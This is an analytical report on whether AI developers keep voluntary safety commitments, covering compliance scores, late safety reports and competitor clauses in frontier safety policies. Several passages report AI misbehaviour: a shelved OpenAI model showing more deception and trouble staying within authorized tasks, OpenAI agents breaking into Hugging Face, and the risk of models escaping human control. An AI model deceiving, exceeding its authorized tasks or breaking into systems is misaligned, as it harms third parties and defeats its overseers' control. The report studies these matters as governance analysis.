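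King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with a safety program run by American nuclear power companies, which reportedly worked much better. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, less competition, and a regulator that could shut down a plant, so it is hard to say how much the small number of companies helped. King and Lenox could rely on legally required emissions reports, but nobody has comparable data on how carefully AI developers test their models.

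### When competition makes developers more careful

Safety can help a developer compete. Some researchers prefer to work for a careful company, and a hospital or bank may pay more for a model that is hard to misuse. Developers would then try to outdo each other on safety, which supporters of this argument call a "race to the top".

More competitors might even help some developers keep their promises. Suppose all developers but one have dropped a promise, and the last one will win every customer who cares about it but lose every customer who doesn't. Ignoring other costs, it gets more than an equal share of the market if more than 1/n of customers care, where n is the number of developers. That is a third of customers with three developers but only 8% with twelve. If a quarter of customers care, however, only three of the twelve developers can each get an equal share from them, so this competition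 could keep some developers to their word but not all.

A race to the top also requires customers who can tell which developers kept the promise. King and Lenox warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that customers may demand more or less safety depending on how developers make money from AI. The Seoul deadline explains the spread of frontier safety policies at least as well as a race to the top does.

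In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to caution gives its rivals a reason to slow down too. A policy that a developer can rewrite at will may not be credible enough to have this effect. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead to premature deployment but can also make firms wait to learn from a rival's experience.

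Fear of a shared disaster may also restrain developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress at rate α and fall with its rival's progress at rate β.

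In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which measures how dangerous it is to race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5, firms that start level can't sustain a slower pace, because either one would gain by racing.
- Between 0.5 and (1 − g)α = 1.0, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 1.0, pacing is stable but constant racing isn't.

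Greater danger can make cooperation easier, as long as the firms recognize it. Secrecy makes cooperation harder, because a firm that races undetected for a year gains a lead of 1 − g, or half a year's progress at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models.

The model has only two firms, so it doesn't show whether twelve could do the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. If a disaster would be equally bad for a firm whoever causes it, the risk can have no effect on the firm's decision to race. That is plausible when a firm expects its rivals to go ahead regardless, and the more rivals it has, the more likely it is that at least one will.

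### The dangers of a small group

Even if a small group of developers keeps its promises better, it may not make the world safer. The condition that lets three developers sustain a safety promise also lets them sustain high prices, which Ivaldi and colleagues wrote their report to help the European Commission prevent. A small group could just as easily let a safety rule lapse together. Customers would then have few alternatives, and with fewer independent teams testing models, a mistake that every team made might go unnoticed.

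If a few companies controlled very capable AI, they would also have a great deal of economic and political power. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Even worthwhile safety rules can protect incumbents, for example if only the largest companies can afford to comply.

### What the record should show

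The number of developers, the abilities of their models and American policy all changed in the same few years, so a general weakening of promises after 2024 would fit several explanations. Checking whether a developer changed a rule before or after a particular rival caught up with it is more informative. A developer's stated reasons are weaker evidence, because blaming competitors sounds better than admitting that a promise was burdensome.

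| What might matter most | What the record should show if so | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | Promises weaken as the group grows, as it did in 2024, and hold steadier when its size is stable | Promises weaken just as fast when the group isn't growing |
| Closeness of the nearest rival | Developers loosen rules soon after a rival catches up or overtakes them, even if the group is small | Developers with a clear lead loosen rules just as often |
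| One developer acting alone | Harm comes from an unusually careless developer while the others keep their word | Many developers break similar promises at about the same time |
| Lack of penalties and outside checks | Signatories do no better than non-signatories, and neglect whatever outsiders can't check | Signatories do clearly better, even on promises that are hard to check |
| Race to the top | Stronger policies spread, and developers that weaken theirs lose staff or customers | Developers weaken their policies at no visible cost |
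| Fear of a shared disaster | Developers become more cautious after alarming incidents, even with rivals close behind | Developers go on racing after such incidents |

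## Have the signatories done what they promised?

The signatories have only partly done what they promised. The developers closest to the frontier have mostly published the documents they promised, though some were late, while several signatories further from it have published nothing. It is much harder to establish whether anyone has done the safety work the documents describe, because nearly all the evidence comes from the developers themselves.

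### Scores on the White House commitments

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues made the most thorough check of compliance with the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 smaller duties, using the original wording, and looked for evidence that each of the sixteen signatories had carried out each duty. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each duty with sufficient evidence and none otherwise. Two of the researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

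The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The duties varied at least as much as the companies did:

| Duty | Companies with sufficient public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
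| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for every type of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public information with governments | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best at describing what their models can do, which they would presumably do anyway to attract customers. All sixteen got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. The best score for a whole commitment, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images.

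The lowest score was for protecting model weights, at 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points, and the highest scorers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each got two points out of three. The score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34%.

The scoring method would produce this pattern even if every company guarded its weights perfectly, because a company that discloses nothing about its security gets a zero. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself support the theory that companies neglect whatever outsiders can't check. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept that too much openness about security could help thieves, but they note that for each security point, at least one company disclosed enough to earn it, so the others could probably disclose more.

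Some scores may be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, because a company may have already been doing what it promised before it signed.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. The signing date probably doesn't explain the gap, because the July scores varied with membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The six July signatories that belonged to it had the highest scores, averaging 74%, while the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. The Forum's published guidance on keeping such commitments may have helped its members, but they were also building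 the kind of models the commitments were written for, whereas some of the later signatories hardly develop models.

### The Seoul deadline

The UK and South Korean governments gave the Seoul signatories until the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 to publish a safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), summarizes the same results as six companies that complied fully, four partly and six that fell short.

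The grades depend on one group's view of what a good framework contains. A count of published documents is less open to dispute. METR (2025) listed frameworks from twelve companies in March 2025, though xAI's was still a draft. METR listed the same twelve companies in December, so no others had published a framework in those nine months.

The table combines those lists with the current one in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

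| Status | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI | 11 |
| Draft by March 2025, finished version in August | xAI | 1 |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) | 2 |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai | 6 |

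MLex (2025) noted that the four last-minute signatories significantly increased the number of Chinese companies on the list. Of those four, the American companies Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, but the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI have not.

Assessments conflict even on whether a framework exists. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recorded Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented. METR lists no framework for Z.ai, and in July 2026 the institute also recorded it as unpublished. In 2025 the institute described xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", which was xAI's own description in a survey. In 2026 xAI didn't answer the survey, and the institute described implementation as "in progress".

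### What the frameworks contain

A company can meet the deadline by publishing a document that omits much of what it promised, such as risk thresholds or a rule for when to stop. According to METR, nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, and nine specify when the company would halt a deployment. Only eight do both: those of Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy by December 2025, but by this stricter test only eight had delivered the core of the promise.

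METR recorded only whether each element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the quality of the same twelve companies' frameworks. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every peer would score only 54%. Many of the commitments are also so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

Vague commitments are a serious problem for any study of compliance. If a framework says the company will test its models "as appropriate", almost any amount of testing complies. A developer that makes precise promises is more likely to be seen breaking one, so counting broken promises could make the vaguest developer look the most reliable.

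### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, covering their practices as well as their documents. It uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts read files on each company and graded the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had already described a growing divide in that earlier edition between three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the rest.

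Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks, but the institute found none for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai had promised to publish one when they signed the Seoul commitments, and neither had done so sixteen months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise.

The reviewers also found gaps at the companies with the best grades:

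- None had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people do something harmful, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.
- Almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests.
- OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

Most of these gaps aren't broken promises, because the Seoul commitments don't require uplift trials or independent reviews of safety tests. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause, but that concerns how durable the promises are rather than whether the companies complied with them.

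The index has weaknesses of its own. The institute can't verify companies' official reports, so it assumes they are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement among reviewers or an average of an A and an F.

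Mistral objected to the whole approach, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalizes open models. It argued that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models that anyone can examine are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else."

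Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. For example, one is whether a developer prevents customers from training away a model's safeguards, which a developer that publishes its weights can't do. But this doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework. Meta published one in early 2025, when its best models were open-weight, and Mistral was already publishing weights when it signed in Seoul.

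Axios raises a different objection, that the Future of Life Institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and it says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure". Two of the 37 indicators give companies credit for how they respond to the institute itself, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute lists among its projects.

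This is a good reason to be cautious about the grades. A panel that worried less about extreme risks might have given Anthropic a B+ and treated xAI's missing tests as minor. But the finding that Mistral and Z.ai have no framework doesn't depend on views about extreme risks, and METR reached the same conclusion.

### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, reporting what the model can do, how they tested it and what the tests found. The White House and Seoul signatories promised such reports. In 2025, three developers released important models without a report or published it weeks after the release.

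| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February, 23 days later | It had tested the system before release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, 22 days later | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None of its own | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August, 42 days later | An adviser said xAI had tested it for dangerous capabilities |

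Paying customers had been using deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, for three weeks before OpenAI published its system card. The delay mattered because OpenAI wrote in the card, in a passage that METR quotes, that versions of such models without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI may well have made the right decision about releasing the safeguarded version, but nobody outside the company could examine its reasons until the card was published.

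Google told TechCrunch that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Google labeled the model "experimental", but within a week anyone with a free account could use it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers.

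OpenAI's answer about GPT-4.1 depends on what counts as a frontier model. GPT-4.1 was cheaper and in some respects weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models, so OpenAI probably complied with the letter of its White House commitments, which cover only models beyond the frontier. But each developer decides which of its models are at the frontier, so any developer could use the same argument to avoid publishing an inconvenient report.

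xAI was late with both its framework and its report on Grok 4. Its draft framework of February 2025 promised a revised version within three months. The finished one is dated 20 August, the same day as the Grok 4 report, so xAI missed the Seoul deadline by six months and its own by three. This is the clearest breach of the four cases because the promise had a date attached. The reporting promises have none, and a company could argue that a report three weeks after release still keeps them.

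These delays came during a period of fast releases, soon after DeepSeek had nearly matched OpenAI's best model. The timing would fit the theory that close rivals make developers cut corners, but none of the companies cited competition as the reason. Four well-known cases also can't show how common such delays are. Measuring that would require comparing the release and report dates of every near-frontier model.

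### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

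This is good evidence that a safety standard can stop a product a company wants to sell, but weaker evidence that a published commitment can. METR lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement as the three risk categories in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which leaves out deception. OpenAI may therefore have applied an internal standard stricter than its public one. If so, outsiders could not have held OpenAI to it, and OpenAI could relax it without announcing a change.

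OpenAI also had unusual reasons to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the report about the shelved model came out a day before the White House accord. Its caution fits the prediction that developers become more careful after alarming incidents, though OpenAI may also have been worried about its reputation. The setback was limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

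Outsiders learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI held it back. If a developer instead releases a model that failed an internal test, outsiders may never learn of the failure. Known cases could therefore make developers look more reliable than they are.

### Publishing a document and being safer

The Seoul signatories agreed to publish a framework to "demonstrate how they have achieved" the other commitments. The framework was supposed to be evidence of safety work, but most compliance counts treat publishing it as fulfilling those commitments.

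The index allows a rough comparison of companies with and without a framework. The five with one averaged 1.8 overall, and the four without one averaged 0.6. Part of that gap exists because frameworks and signed commitments count toward the score. The averages are closer, at about 1.5 and 1.0, in the one area that focuses on outcomes, including safety benchmarks and real incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework, each got a C− in this area, higher than Meta (D−) and xAI (F), which both have one.

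xAI shows most clearly how little a document can guarantee. The Future of Life Institute reports that no procedure in xAI's framework connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. xAI could therefore follow the framework exactly and still release a model that had crossed one of its thresholds.

The public also can't tell how well companies have kept their promise to share information. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to tell each other about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, and in February 2026 the Forum announced that they had done so. It didn't disclose which companies had shared information or what kind.

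Better evidence would come from outsiders who could check whether a company ran its tests properly and whether its safeguards worked. Duball reports that the White House accord of September 2026 requires audits of this kind, but the accord is too recent to have a record. November's Paris Call is also too recent. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized it for lacking enforcement power.

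### Early leaders, later entrants and open-weight developers

The next table compares the nine companies in the index. The White House score is the share of the 30 duties a company met, and a dash means the company never signed.

| Developer | Founded | Country | Weights of best models (mid-2026) | Framework | White House score | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | US | Closed | Yes | 80% | 2.66 |
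| OpenAI | 2015 | US | Closed | Yes | 83% | 2.28 |
| Google | 1998 | US | Closed | Yes | 77% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 2004 | US | Closed, previously open | Yes | 67% | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | China | Open | Promised, none found | – | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | 1999 | China | Partly open | Never promised | – | 0.87 |
| xAI | 2023 | US | Closed | Yes, late | – | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | China | Open | Never promised | – | 0.47 |
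| Mistral | 2023 | France | Mostly open | Promised, none found | – | 0.33 |

The early leaders score higher than the later entrants. The three companies founded in 2023 have the three lowest scores, which would happen once in 84 times if age made no difference. But the top four companies are all American, which would happen about once in 25 times if country made no difference. With nine companies and several possible explanations, it isn't surprising to find patterns like these after seeing the scores. Anthropic ranks first although it is the fourth-youngest company in the table, so a company's priorities may matter more than its age.

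Country and business model are almost impossible to separate here, because all five American companies keep their best models closed, while the other four release the weights of at least some of their leading models. An American open-weight developer close to the frontier, or a Chinese developer that kept all its models closed, would help show which of the two matters.

The twenty Seoul signatories are a somewhat better sample. Nine of the eleven American companies have published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere: Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and the United Arab Emirates' G42. If nationality made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in fifteen. None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. This may partly reflect China's different system, in which developers must report some incidents to the authorities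 and the public sees little of what they report. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules to make the comparison fairer, but companies that report to the government still haven't kept a promise to publish.

Open-weight developers have a poor record as well. Five of the six signatories with no framework (01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai) publish model weights. Meta and Nvidia show that a developer can publish weights and still have a framework. But an open-weight developer with an honest framework would have to say when it would refuse to publish a model, and a company whose business depends on publishing may be reluctant to put that in writing.

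Larger signatories have not always done more to keep their promises. Magic, a small start-up, published a framework, while IBM and Samsung produced only narrower documents. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last in the White House study, although it had signed only five months before the study's evidence cutoff and was not a frontier developer.

Closeness to the frontier may be a better explanation. Five of the six Seoul signatories that were at most twelve months behind the frontier in August 2026 have published a framework, compared with seven of the other fourteen. The developers facing the most competition therefore kept this promise more often than the rest, perhaps because journalists and governments watch them more closely. But publishing a framework takes few resources and doesn't delay a model. The late and missing safety reports came from three of those five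 developers, and publishing those reports on time could have required delaying a finished product by several weeks.

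## Why have leading developers rewritten their commitments?

By October 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had frontier safety policies that took other developers' models into account. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic mainly attributes the change to competition, but the timing is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that developers may loosen a rule when it is about to become burdensome.

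The table follows Google DeepMind's and Meta's policies to October 2025 and the other two to December 2026.

| Date | Policy | Main change concerning pauses or rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Promises to pause if safeguards aren't ready |
| 2023 | OpenAI, first version | No competitor clause |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | No competitor clause |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Adds a broad competitor clause |
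| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Makes safeguards depend partly on other developers |
| February 2025 | Meta, first version | Counts a risk as critical only if Meta's model is essential to it |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Drops a promise to define each safety level in advance |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Adds a competitor clause |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excludes more kinds of insiders from its security standard |
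| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Narrows its competitor clause |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause |
| April–July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1–3.4 | Adds that it may still pause, and redefines two thresholds |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Is rewriting its framework |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. If Anthropic became able to build a model before it had the required safeguards, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which its partners would keep access to older models.

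Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. It would loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting its rules "unilaterally" and that the pause was perhaps their most notable part.

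Version 2.0 added a much broader exception, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

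This competitor clause was in a footnote, while version 2.2 still opened by calling the policy a public commitment. GovAI points out that the footnote made all the commitments conditional in principle, and that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. The new version changed protection against the theft of model weights by state-level attackers (RAND Security Level 4) from a requirement for more dangerous future models to a recommendation.

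Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with biological weapons. It also introduced a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. The old policy set strong future safeguards as the default, which Anthropic could lower if rivals did less. The new policy sets a weaker default and promises stronger safeguards only if rivals have them or Anthropic has a clear lead.

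### When would Anthropic delay a model now?

Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, a term based on the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met in either of two cases:

- its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five)
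- it observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if better methods and more compute normally amount to a ninefold increase a year, doubling would require about an 81-fold increase in a year.

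| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
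| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor has a highly capable model, or soon will, and its safeguards are weak | No promise to delay |

Anthropic can still pause in other situations and says it "would strongly consider" doing so. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

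A single competitor that catches up can end the first promise, while the second depends on how many rivals there are. If each rival with a highly capable model independently has a 10% chance of having weak safeguards, the chance that all of them have strong ones is 81% with two rivals and 31% with eleven.

These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. So Anthropic may already expect to build a highly capable model, but it would be difficult to show that no competitor, including OpenAI, will soon have one too.

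Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's judgment. METR, which saw an unredacted version of the August Risk Report, calculated from the report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required doubling. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speedup in 2025 came from other factors, though it believed its models had been a key factor in keeping up the faster pace since then. The public version left out some evidence, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. Competition therefore also limits what Anthropic discloses in the reports that were supposed to make up for the dropped promise.

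### The competitor clauses of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that kind of risk. It must meet all of these conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed that the situation has occurred
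- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

One careless rival is enough to trigger the clause. If each rival has the same 10% chance of triggering it, the chance that at least one will is 19% with two rivals and 69% with eleven.

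*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way. It is unclear what will happen to the competitor clause. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September, it strengthened its safeguards instead of lowering them.

Google DeepMind's clause was vaguer than OpenAI's. In February 2025, the company said its adoption of the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025, but could still adjust its security levels for a model if the model lacked "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweighed the risks. The later version has a more specific condition, but lacks OpenAI's promise to keep safeguards stronger than a less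 protective rival's.

Meta built the comparison into its critical threshold. Under its February 2025 policy, a model reaches the threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If another available model could enable the same attack, Meta's model might never count as critical, and Meta would have no critical-level safeguards to lower. This may make its rule the loosest of the four, although Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies it.

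### Can a rival's model be the baseline?

Six of the thirteen organizations that had a frontier safety policy in October 2025 took rivals' models into account, at least implicitly. Two of these were Microsoft, which compares its models with available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon, which compares its models with "existing tools".

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond some baseline, is an ordinary idea. European transport regulators, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. Using a competitor as the baseline is more unusual. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers.

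To use a competitor clause properly, a developer has to know that a rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. Each is difficult to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. A rival may also exaggerate its model's abilities or keep some of its safeguards secret.

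Even with perfect information, the argument holds better for some risks than for others. A terrorist who can already use a dangerous model may gain little from a second one, assuming the terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing by combining the two. The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot that does the same exposes more patients.

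This argument is weakest for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. The second developer nearly doubles the risk, so it can't reasonably call its contribution negligible.

### How the permitted minimum can fall

Suppose developers A, B and C have equally capable models, and each must block 90% of harmful requests. D, a newcomer, releases a comparable model that blocks only 60%. This triggers the others' competitor clauses, which could be of two kinds:

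- A loose clause allows any "small" increase in risk. Here, that means a developer may go up to five percentage points below its weakest rival.
- A strict clause requires a developer to stay at least one point above its weakest rival.

The table shows the lowest level that each clause permits after each event, assuming that A, B and C each go as low as they can.

| Event | Loose clause | Strict clause |
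|---|---|---|
| Before D's release | 90% | 90% |
| D releases a model that blocks 60% | 55% | 61% |
| A lowers its safeguards | 50% | 61% |
| B lowers its safeguards | 45% | 61% |
| C lowers its safeguards | 40% | 61% |
| E, another newcomer, releases a model that blocks 30% | 25% | 31% |

Under the loose clause, A, B and C all end up with weaker safeguards than D. The sudden drop after D's release is what Williams and colleagues call a "race to the bottom", in which a single developer lowers the standard for everyone. The five-point steps that follow are what they call a "boiling frog", because each change looks small but the total is large.

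Under the strict clause, the fall stops just above the weakest rival's level. A larger group of rivals is more likely to include a very weak one. If rivals' levels were random and evenly spread between 0% and 100%, the weakest of two would average 33% and the weakest of eleven would average 8%.

OpenAI's real clause is closer to the strict one. Its public announcement would give critics a chance to object, and the need for rigorous confirmation should slow the process, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. Anthropic's clause in versions 2.0 to 2.2 was closer to the loose one, since it set no minimum and required only a "small" increase in risk. Version 3.0 improves on this because Anthropic promises to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,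 if it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead with a model.

Lawsuits could also restrain developers. A company that introduces a safeguard and later weakens it can't easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who became ill after working in several asbestos mines. In some jurisdictions each mine would be liable, even though better protection at any single mine would not have prevented the illness.

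### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

In version 3.0, Anthropic's argument against promising a unilateral pause has three premises:

1. The overall risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
2. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".
3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

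Anthropic concludes that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others continued. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The first premise is true, but it doesn't show that one developer's pause achieves nothing. Suppose Anthropic and one rival each pose an independent 1% risk of disaster. If Anthropic paused, the total risk would fall from about 2% to 1%, so the pause would do net harm only if it raised the rival's risk above about 2%. With eleven such rivals, it would do net harm if it raised their risk by an average of more than about 0.1 percentage points each. More rivals could therefore strengthen Anthropic's argument, if a pause does make rivals more dangerous.

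The second premise depends on which developers would lead if one paused. At the end of 2025, only OpenAI and Google scored higher than Anthropic or within eight points of it on Epoch AI's capability index, and both had published frontier safety policies. A pause by Anthropic would therefore have left those two in the lead, at least for a while, rather than the least careful developers in the industry. The premise was more plausible by August 2026, when eight developers were within eight points of the leader.

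A pause might even slow rivals down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges that being ahead "accelerates the field", although he also thinks it gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices. GovAI adds that a pause would credibly signal danger and could prompt governments to act. Anthropic's partial answer is that its tests are often too ambiguous to persuade anyone else.

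The third premise depends on how long the pause lasts. Under the 2023 policy, existing models were expected to stay available during a pause, so Anthropic would still have had revenue and models to study. The best score on Epoch AI's index was rising by about 14 points a year, so a six-month pause would have set Anthropic back about seven points. That is a large loss, but it is roughly equal to the gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026. A pause of several years would be much more damaging, and the original promise did not limit how long a pause could last.

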